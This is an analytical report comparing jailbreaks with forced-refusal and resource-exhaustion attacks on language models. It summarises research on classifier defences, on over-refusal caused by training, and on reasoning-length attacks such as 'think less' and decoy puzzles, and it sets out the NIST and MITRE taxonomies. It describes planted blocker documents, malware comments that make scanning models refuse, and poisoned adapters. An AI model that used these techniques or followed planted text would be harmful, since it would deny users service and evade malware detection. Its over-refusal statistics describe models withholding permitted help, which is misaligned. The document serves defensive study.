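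In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared an older design, which checked prompts and replies separately, with three newer ones that read each reply together with its prompt. They paid people to look for jailbreaks, and counted a vulnerability as serious when one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

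| System | Real traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 |
| Prompt and reply together | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 |
| The same, in two stages | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 |

All three newer designs refused less traffic than the old one and had fewer known vulnerabilities. The final system's figure is based on just one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the old rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, where the old rate would have produced about 19, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the overall improvement. But the researchers changed the questions and payments during the project, and the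 systems protected different models, which could account for some of the difference.

The final system refuses more traffic than the two-stage system before it, so some of the trade-off may remain among the better designs. Its first stage checks the main model's internal activity, which takes little compute. If an exchange looks suspicious, as about 5.5% of traffic did, this stage sends it to a stronger classifier instead of refusing it. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores.

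A second check can also improve the results in the million-request example. Suppose the strict filter sends every request it would have blocked to a second classifier, which clears 95% of the harmless requests and wrongly clears 2% of the harmful ones. The service now stops about 951 harmful requests and 1,500 harmless ones, which is better on both counts than the lenient filter alone. An attacker would have to trigger both classifiers to force a refusal, but text that triggers only the first still makes the service run the second.

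Cunningham and colleagues found that a system can stop more jailbreaks without refusing more ordinary requests. But they measured refusals on traffic where nobody had planted text to set off the classifiers, so their results don't show whether the newer system is harder for an attacker to trick into refusing legitimate requests.

### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Many refusals come from the model's training, where there is no separate threshold to adjust. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* attributes the spread of these refusals to harmless cues in the training examples. For example, the cues in a request for help creating a fake testimonial video include "create a video" and "can you help me".

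To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests so that only the harmless parts remained. They used a version of Llama 3 that other developers had trained not to refuse, and which refused only 3.6% of the rewritten requests. They then trained it to minimise

loss = *α* × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − *α*) × (loss on answering harmless requests)

When the model learned only from refusals (*α* = 1), it refused all the rewritten requests. With *α* = 0.2, it refused 71%. The rate fell to 45% when the researchers reworded the requests to be much less like the originals, which supports the explanation that refusals spread to requests that resemble the originals.

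Their remedy pairs the rewritten requests with helpful answers and uses them as the harmless part of the training data. The next table compares this with training the same Llama 3 model on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions.

| Harmless training data | General requests refused | Maths problems refused | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
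| No safety training | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Alpaca, about 22,000 examples | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Rewritten requests, 248 examples | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The remedy greatly reduces refusals, but it also lets through more harmful requests than Alpaca does. Across the paper's four combinations of model and training method, refusals fell in 19 of 20 comparisons and stayed at zero in the other, while harmful answers increased in all 12 comparisons that measured them. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good responses, the share of harmful requests it answered on one test rose from 8.2% to 25.3%. The researchers write that their method brings refusals below the level before safety training, but the table shows that the model refused 21.1% of general requests with the method, compared with 5.0% before that training.

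The size of the tradeoff varied widely. If the rates for general and harmful requests applied to the million requests above, replacing Alpaca with the rewritten requests would produce about 66 more harmful answers and 361,000 fewer refusals of harmless requests. That is more than 5,000 refusals avoided for each extra harmful answer, compared with about 357 for the lenient filter. Some training data was worse on both measures. When the researchers made the harmless examples moderately less similar to the harmful ones, the model refused 54.6% of general requests and answered 3.5% of harmful ones. With even less similar examples, both rates rose, to 60.3% and 4.2%.

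The comparison with Alpaca makes the remedy look better than it should, because no developer would release a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems. The researchers also identified refusals by looking for typical phrases, which can lead to serious errors in judging whether a harmful answer is useful. Most of the tests used plainly harmful requests without a jailbreak. The exception was a test on Llama 2 that began the model's reply with words of agreement. In that test, the remedy raised the attack's success rate from 18.2% to 25.1% on the same set of harmful requests.

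Other training methods may avoid this trade-off. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) notes that over-refusal usually grows as models become safer, and tests a method that spreads safety behaviour more widely through a model. Over-refusal increased slightly on Gemma-2-2B but stayed the same or fell slightly on the other models tested.

If fewer harmless phrases trigger refusals, an attacker should have fewer innocent-looking phrases to plant, but neither paper tested this. An attacker can still force refusals by planting an openly dangerous request, as in GuardBreaker.

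Shafran and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing models' scores on safety benchmarks with how easily blocker documents jammed them. Llama-2-7B had the best overall score on the DecodingTrust benchmark and was the easiest to jam. They suggest that a model trained to avoid unsafe answers is easier to push into refusing. However, the comparison covered only three small models, which differ in many other ways, and the rankings on several other benchmarks showed no consistent relationship with jamming. The blockers also worked when they were designed to make the model say it lacked information, which safety training doesn't obviously explain.

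Their tests of two prompt-injection defences, StruQ and SecAlign, are better evidence because they compared the same models with and without each defence. StruQ mostly made the optimised blockers more effective, while SecAlign made them less effective. A defence can therefore increase or reduce the risk of denial of service, depending on what it trains the model to do.

### Reasoning as a defence and a target

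More reasoning can give a model time to notice that an instruction comes from an attacker. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. In one set of tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to make it answer 42 or another wrong number. For a fixed amount of attack text, the attacker's success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also defeated most instructions planted in web pages.

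Forty human testers then tried to make o1-preview break its safety rules at five levels of reasoning. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, but the three levels in between hardly differed, at 15.6 to 16.8. Longer reasoning gave little protection when an automated attacker could reword a harmful request until its purpose was unclear. For example, the attacker could turn a question about planning a crime into a general question about privacy, which the rules might allow the model to answer.

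Using longer reasoning as a defence gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues demonstrated a "think less" attack, which gets a model to shorten its reasoning and so makes it easier to mislead. The attack worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A monitor can look for it by checking for unusually low token use.

Zaremba and colleagues also noticed the opposite problem, in which the model gets stuck in long, unproductive reasoning, and called it "nerd sniping". At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than on typical cases. Long reasoning therefore isn't necessarily careful, though this doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the failures, because confusing inputs might both prolong reasoning and lead to mistakes. They suggested that attackers could cause the problem deliberately, and later attacks such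 as OverThink make models waste reasoning tokens in this way.

Later work on open models also found a benefit, within limits. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) controlled the reasoning length of 12 models by cutting the reasoning short or telling the model to continue. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens and about 75% with 16,000. The prompts told the model to ignore instructions in the data, so longer reasoning may have helped mainly by giving it time to apply that rule. Longer reasoning did not have the same effect on plainly harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

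These results weaken the idea that stronger defences simply trade jailbreaks for denial of service. A planted instruction to refuse is also a prompt injection, so longer reasoning could plausibly prevent some forced refusals, though Wu and colleagues didn't test that kind of instruction. But the larger budget that may protect shoppers from refusals could also raise the deployer's bill. At the retailer's price of $25 per million output tokens, 100 reasoning tokens cost a quarter of a cent and 16,000 cost 40 cents. A model that decides for itself how long to reason won't use 16,000 tokens on an ordinary question, but a decoy problem could make it do so.

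How much protection the extra tokens provide also depends on the model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that longer reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and that training on attacked data can increase this gain. For a model without such training, a higher token limit may add little robustness while letting an attacker waste more tokens.

Longer reasoning can also create a weakness if outsiders can read it. Wu and colleagues checked whether the reasoning contained material the attacker wanted, even when the final answer was safe. By that measure, one 14-billion-parameter model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning budget grew. The harm depends on the attack. If the visible reasoning includes a secret password, the password has already leaked, but a model that mentions a planted instruction before rejecting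 it may have done nothing wrong.

### When a check gives no verdict

A safety check may crash, run out of time or return an answer that the software can't read. The deployer has to decide in advance whether the system should fail open, by letting the item through, or fail closed, by holding it back. This decision is separate from the threshold, which applies only when the check produces a score.

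Let *p* be the probability that an item without a verdict is harmful. If *H* is the cost of letting through a harmful item and *D* the cost of holding back a harmless one, holding is better when

*p* > *D* / (*H* + *D*)

If letting a harmful item through is 100 times as bad as holding back a harmless one, the system should fail closed once *p* exceeds about 1%. In the million-request example, only 0.1% of requests are harmful, so failing open would be better during an ordinary fault that affects all requests equally. But an attacker can cause missing verdicts on purpose. In the earlier malware scanner example, a model's refusal raised the probability that a file was malicious from 1% to 34%. A deployer who sets *p* to the usual share of harmful items would underestimate the danger.

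That scanner should fail closed. If the model won't analyse a script, the system should hold the file, because a short delay does much less harm than running malware on a company's computers. A hospital assistant that finds allergy records for staff in an emergency should fail open if its offensive-language filter returns no verdict. The staff have already signed in, the assistant can't change the records, and a delay could hurt a patient. The hospital can log the request and review it later. The assistant should still fail closed if the failed check is the one that confirms who is asking.

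*From Shield to Target* warns that an overloaded safety check can leave an agent unguarded if the system fails open, meaning that it lets actions proceed when the check doesn't finish.

A deployer can set different rules for different actions. An agent that gets no verdict could keep reading public pages but wait before it sends money or deletes files. It could also run a second check, preferably one that works differently, such as a sandbox in the scanner's case.

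Human reviewers can settle cases that the automated checks can't, but only a limited number. In the million-request example, spending two minutes on each blocked request would take about 1,030 hours with the strict filter and about 200 with the lenient one. An attacker who triggers more blocks makes everyone in the queue wait longer. Reviewers can handle the most urgent or dangerous cases first, but the deployer still needs a rule for requests that nobody reaches in time.

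## Whether these attacks are a separate category from jailbreaks

The jailbreaker and the reviewer who attacked the retailer's assistant in the opening example wanted opposite things. Whether their attacks belong in separate categories depends partly on what the categories are for. Hyrum Anderson of Cisco, who helped write NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, says that taxonomies organise people's understanding of "attack methods, capabilities, and objectives" and improve communication in a fast-moving field. But a single list can't easily sort by methods and objectives at once, and the main taxonomies differ in which they put first.

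### Where NIST puts each attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), classifies attacks first by the property of a system that the attacker wants to violate. For generative models, it draws separate circles for availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Around each circle it places the capabilities an attacker would need, such as sending queries, editing documents the model reads, altering its training data or controlling its parameters, and it links particular attacks to those capabilities. Jailbreaking belongs to the misuse circle and "increased computation" to the availability circle, which seems to settle that denial-of-service attacks are a separate category from jailbreaks.

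But the index lists prompt injection under all four goals, and even jailbreaking appears twice. Vassilev and colleagues list it both as an attack by a direct user and as a method of indirect prompt injection that violates integrity, in which planted text replaces the deployer's instructions with the attacker's.

This scheme covers forced refusal but doesn't name it. The planted review counts as an availability attack because it stops the assistant from giving helpful answers, but none of Vassilev and colleagues' examples is a plain refusal of the user's question. In one fairly close example, the attacker tells the model to replace letters in retrieved text with look-alike characters, so that the software's next steps fail.

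The taxonomy fits less well when the attacker uses another route. Text that trips a safeguard classifier makes it misclassify a harmless request, which Vassilev and colleagues would call evasion and list under integrity. They list data poisoning under availability, but put "targeted poisoning", which changes a model's behaviour on chosen inputs, under integrity. Al Mamun and colleagues' adapters, which make a model refuse questions about one group, could go under either. These attacks fall under different headings even though a user can get the same unhelpful reply from each. The taxonomy excludes over-refusal because it covers only failures caused by an attacker.

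Resource-consumption attacks are easier to classify, though their classification has some gaps. Vassilev and colleagues list misuse, privacy and integrity as possible goals of people who prompt a model directly, but not availability, although their diagram connects it to direct prompting. The diagram also includes "increased computation", which is missing from the index of attacks on generative models. This omission may be a mistake: according to the report's publication record, NIST identified an error in June 2025 on the page that contains this part of the index and plans to correct it in a later revision.

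The index also has a fifth heading, for supply-chain attacks, which describes how an attacker gets in rather than what the attacker wants. A poisoned adapter from a public platform would fall under this heading whatever its maker wanted it to do. Cisco explains that the diagram omits supply-chain attacks because they aren't a violation specific to a model.

### MITRE's catalogue of attacks

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, organises its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, *ATLAS* (2020), differently. The July 2026 version separates tactics from techniques. A tactic is what an attacker is trying to achieve at one stage of an operation, such as gaining access or avoiding detection, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The "Impact" tactic covers disrupting a system, tampering with it and eroding people's confidence in it.

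Two of MITRE's techniques cover resource consumption. "Denial of AI Service" covers floods of requests and inputs that need a lot of useless computation. "Cost Harvesting" covers attempts to hurt the victim financially. Since March 2026, MITRE has divided it into three forms: many ordinary queries, fewer but more expensive ones, and text that leads an agent to make needless tool calls or delegate tasks to itself in a loop. MITRE distinguishes all of these from resource hijacking, in which attackers use the victim's computing power for their own purposes.

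The two entries overlap because cost harvesting can also fill queues until legitimate users lose the service, as MITRE notes. Neither entry mentions refusals. A closer match is "Erode AI Model Integrity", in which attackers use hostile inputs to worsen a model's performance until the victim stops trusting it and wastes time doing the model's work by hand. That could describe a retailer whose assistant keeps refusing requests. But the entry is about trust declining over time, while a shopper whose question goes unanswered is harmed immediately.

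GuardBreaker, the comment that UAC-0099 put in its malware, fits better under the tactic "Defense Evasion", which includes avoiding detection by AI-enabled malware detectors. A forced refusal can therefore be classified in MITRE's scheme by its purpose, even where no entry describes the refusal itself. An attack on the people behind the model can be classified this way too. The entry "Spamming AI System with Chaff Data" includes flooding human reviewers with trivial events, much like the attack on a review queue in the previous section, but does not specify whether those events come from refusals.

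MITRE defines a jailbreak as getting a model to bypass its safety behaviour and produce output that it should withhold. A forced refusal instead blocks output that the model should produce. MITRE's definition is broader than NIST's because it also covers changes to a model's parameters. The more important difference is that MITRE treats a jailbreak as a means of getting past the model's guardrails (again Defense Evasion) or taking control of an agent's tools, which MITRE calls "Privilege Escalation". Denial of service is an effect, so under this scheme the two aren't competing categories, and a single attack can involve both.

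MITRE also rates how far each technique in the catalogue has progressed from theory to use. It rates jailbreaks "Realized", Denial of AI Service "Demonstrated" and Cost Harvesting only "Feasible". The last rating is consistent with the public record, since no denial-of-wallet attack had been publicly confirmed as of July 2026. Defences are less developed too. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of countermeasures, has pages for Denial of AI Service and Cost Harvesting, but neither page yet connects the attack to the files, traffic or other objects that a defender could protect.

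### Jailbreaks as one kind of coercion

Geiping and colleagues start by asking whether someone who can type free text into a model can make it do anything it is technically able to do, rather than starting from harms. Under this framing, a jailbreak is one of several aims. Others include extracting a hidden system prompt, getting the model to show the user a chosen link, taking over how an application runs, and denying service through extremely long output.

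In their simplest test, which had no harmful purpose, Geiping and colleagues looked for a string of 256 tokens that would make a small Llama 2 chat model reply with a fixed sequence of random numbers. The model produced the sequence every time it was given the string, and had practically no chance of producing it otherwise. This shows that a search method designed for jailbreaks doesn't depend on forbidden content. The model dates from 2023, so the result doesn't show how easily anyone could do this to a current one.

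The search also found strings that used some of the same tricks for different aims. Some imitated programming commands, and others left brackets open in the user's message, so that the model seemed to lose track of where the user's text ended and its own began. Geiping and colleagues also cite Wolf and colleagues, who proved that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt exists to bring about any behaviour that a model has some chance of showing. Since every safety-trained model sometimes refuses and sometimes writes at length, the result would cover both forced refusals and runaway replies.

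Geiping and colleagues don't list forced refusal among the attacker's aims, but it would be easy to add, since the attacker would only need to use a refusal as the target text in their search. Their view fits less well when the attack doesn't coerce the model through its input. A flood of ordinary questions leaves every reply normal, and a poisoned adapter changes the model before it receives any input. The theorem also concerns only what a model generates, so it doesn't show that an attacker can exceed an output cap that the server enforces.

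### The case for separation

One argument for a separate category is that these attacks harm a different security property, availability. A shopper who jailbreaks the assistant gets past a restriction, but other shoppers still receive prompt answers. A reviewer who forces refusals stops the assistant from helping shoppers, even though its rules on dangerous content remain intact. Either attack can succeed without the other, so a retailer who has tested only for jailbreaks knows little about whether the assistant will stay available.

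Attackers can combine denial of service with other harms. A model may refuse a demand for an extremely long reply, as Gemma 2 9B often did. Someone who used a jailbreak to overcome such refusals would break a restriction and use up computing time with the same prompt. MITRE also warns that an attacker may disrupt a system as cover for stealing data. One incident can therefore need two labels, even though the categories are distinct.

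Another way to separate the two is by who they harm. A jailbreaker uses the model directly and usually wants its answer, whereas a denial-of-service attack harms another user or whoever pays for the model. This distinction works well for forced refusals, because someone who types a refusal trigger into a private chat blocks only their own answer. To harm others, an attacker has to reach their requests through a document, a template, a shared conversation or the model's training.

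Asking whether the attacker and the user are the same person works much less well for resource-consumption attacks, because a direct user can attack the provider. In Fill and Squeeze, the attacker sends requests through an ordinary account to slow down the other customers. Someone who sends wasteful prompts to the retailer's free chatbot also uses it directly, just as the jailbreaker does. Jailbreaks can also have outside victims. If a person follows the prohibited instructions and injures somebody, the injured person may never have used the model. The test therefore separates direct attacks from indirect ones more reliably than it separates jailbreaks from denial of service.

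The standard for success also differs, because a jailbreaker may need only one harmful answer, while an attack generally has to work often or at a large scale to count as denial of service.

Someone who takes the coercion view could argue that both attacks use the same search with different targets. The attacker chooses a target, measures how close the model's reply comes to it, and changes the input. The search produces a jailbreak when the target is an agreeable opening, and the kind of text that Shafran and colleagues put in their blocker documents when the target is a refusal. This is a good reason for researchers to share tools, and for defenders to expect that a better search method for jailbreaks will soon produce better blockers.

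A shared search method is a weaker reason to merge the categories, because the results still have to be measured differently. Geiping and colleagues normally scored an attack by how much of the target text appeared in 50 replies. For denial of service, they counted tokens, since a reply could drift far from the target and still use up the server's time. Many of the attacks in earlier sections also involve no search. The Claude test string came from a documentation page, and GuardBreaker's comment is a plain request.

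The last argument for a separate category is that jailbreaks make refusals less likely, while forced-refusal attacks make them more likely. A team that tracks only jailbreaks could therefore miss that a stricter filter has made refusals easier to force.

The strongest objection to treating these attacks as a separate category is that they often exploit the same weakness as jailbreaks. A model that treats untrusted text as an instruction will follow a planted order to refuse as readily as an order to comply. Vassilev and colleagues describe jailbreaks that set a model's tendency to follow instructions against its safety training. MutedRAG uses the same conflict to force refusals, by placing a dangerous request where the safety training will override the user's harmless one. A defence aimed at the shared weakness, such as SecAlign, can therefore also help against forced refusals.

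Whether an attack pushes a model toward refusing or complying matters when a developer decides how readily a system should refuse. The weakness both kinds of attack share, that a model can obey instructions in the text it reads, matters when the developer decides how the system should treat a retrieved document. Neither idea applies to every attack. Text that triggers a filter by looking dangerous contains no instruction for the model to obey. Resource-consumption attacks have no fixed direction, because a request for endless text succeeds only if the model doesn't refuse. In that respect they are closer to jailbreaks than to forced refusals.

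### Whether forced refusals and runaway replies belong together

That last difference raises doubts about whether "denial of service" is a single category. A shopper who gets a refusal and a shopper whose answer never arrives have both lost the assistant's help, but the two failures look very different to the retailer. The refusal comes within a second or two and costs little, while the runaway reply is slow and expensive.

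An alarm that combines them can miss both. Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 questions with an average of 500 output tokens each, for a total of 500,000. An attacker then forces 500 refusals of 50 tokens each and makes 10 other replies run to 23,000 tokens. The remaining 490 replies are normal. The total is now

500 × 50 + 10 × 23,000 + 490 × 500 = 500,000

The average reply is still 500 tokens and the output bill hasn't changed, although more than half of the shoppers got a refusal or a very long wait. The retailer would notice the refusals by counting them separately, and the long waits by looking at the longest replies.

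The remedies for refusals and stalls also differ, and can conflict. An output cap limits a runaway reply but doesn't prevent a 50-token refusal. Sending a refused question to a second model may get an answer, but the retailer then pays for both attempts, and the cost could be much higher if the second model is more willing to work on a planted puzzle. Removing the planted document helps in both cases, but that remedy depends on how the attack arrived and would work equally well against a planted jailbreak.

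Some attacks are hard to classify as either forced refusals or stalls. Geiping and colleagues found short strings that made a model end its reply immediately. These replies were quick and cheap, like refusals, but they were empty. A reasoning model could also work on a decoy problem for thousands of tokens and then decline to answer. The user would see a refusal, but the operator would be billed as if for a runaway reply. An operator can describe these cases without choosing one label by recording whether the user got a useful answer, how long the reply took and what it cost.

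Denial of wallet is the hardest to group with the other attacks, because the user may still get the right answer without much delay. NIST's diagram puts increased computation under availability, but its taxonomy defines an availability attack as one that disrupts other people's access. MITRE's separate entry for financial harm fits better, at least until the server reaches capacity or the account hits a spending limit and people lose access.

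Grouping forced refusals with stalls is useful for judging whether people can use a service, but less useful for choosing an alarm to detect these attacks. A request doesn't belong in the group merely because it used a lot of compute.

### Six cases sorted three ways

The next table sorts six cases by what the attacker wants, how the attack works and what people lose. The jailbreak entry applies if the attacker wants to waste computing time and cares little about the text.

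| Case | Goal | Technique | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt that yields endless text | Waste resources | Direct prompt | Bills and delays |
| A refusal planted in malware | Avoid detection | Planted text | An unexamined program may run |
| Poisoning that makes a model refuse one topic | Withhold answers | Altered training | Some users get no answer |
| A costly tool loop that still completes its task | Waste resources | Planted text | Bills and delays |
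| Over-refusal without an attacker | None | None | Some users get no answer |
| A jailbreak used to obtain very long output | Waste resources | Direct prompt | Bills and delays |

The prompt that yields endless text and the jailbreak used for long output are the only two attacks grouped together in all three columns. They differ only in whether the attack had to overcome a restriction in the model, which makes it hard to separate jailbreaks cleanly from denial of service. If one model writes endless text on request and another does so only after a jailbreak, the provider suffers the same loss from both.

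If the jailbreaker actually wants the text, such as a complete pirated novel, the goal is to obtain restricted content rather than to deny service. The technique and the amount of computation stay the same. A server's log might look identical in both cases, so the operator may be unable to classify the attack by goal.

The classification of the refusal planted in malware changes most between the schemes. It is grouped by technique with the costly tool loop, because both hide text in material that a model reads. It is grouped by harm with neither the tool loop nor the poisoned model, because the ultimate harm is that a malicious program runs. Vassilev and colleagues would probably treat the model's failure to analyze the malware as a loss of availability, while MITRE would look at the attempt to escape detection. These descriptions are compatible because they cover different stages of the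 same attack.

Topic-specific poisoning and over-refusal differ in goal and technique but cause the same harm. If a medical chatbot refuses to answer a patient, the patient gets no help, whether somebody poisoned the model or its developer trained it badly. A monitor that counts unanswered questions should therefore include both, but an investigator looking for an attacker needs to tell them apart.

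How much forced refusals differ from resource-consumption attacks depends on the example. In the table, the poisoned model differs from the three resource-consumption cases in technique, goal and harm. If a blocker document caused the refusals instead, the technique would match that of the tool loop, and only the goal and harm would differ. The comparison with ordinary jailbreaks also depends on the example. A jailbreak typed in by a shopper differs from a blocker document in all three respects, but an attacker can also plant a jailbreak in a document, and then the technique is the same.

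No two of these categories differ in goal, harm and technique in every case. Forced refusals differ from jailbreaks in goal and harm, because one attacker wants the model to withhold a legitimate answer and the other wants it to give a restricted one. Forced refusals usually differ from resource waste in goal and harm too, though a long wait can end in a refusal. Resource waste is distinct from an ordinary jailbreak but overlaps with one that an attacker uses to obtain long output. Technique doesn't separate the three categories, because planted text can produce any of the three results.

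Sorting attacks by harm is useful to the people who run the service, who can start before they know whether there was an attack. They can use it to decide what to measure and whom to compensate. It also keeps an organisation from treating a good jailbreak score as proof that its assistant is safe to depend on. Sorting by technique is more useful to the engineers fixing the system, because a single change to how the assistant handles retrieved documents may stop a planted refusal, a planted puzzle and a planted jailbreak. It also helps researchers see when they can reuse an existing tool.

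Sorting attacks by goal helps predict what the attacker will do next. A malware writer who wants to avoid detection will probably try to get a false "harmless" verdict if refusals stop working, while someone who wants to hurt the retailer may switch from forcing refusals to running up its bill. But the goal is the hardest of the three to observe. If shoppers complain that the assistant won't answer questions about coats, the retailer knows the harm immediately and may find the planted review within hours, but it may never learn whether a competitor or a prankster wrote it.
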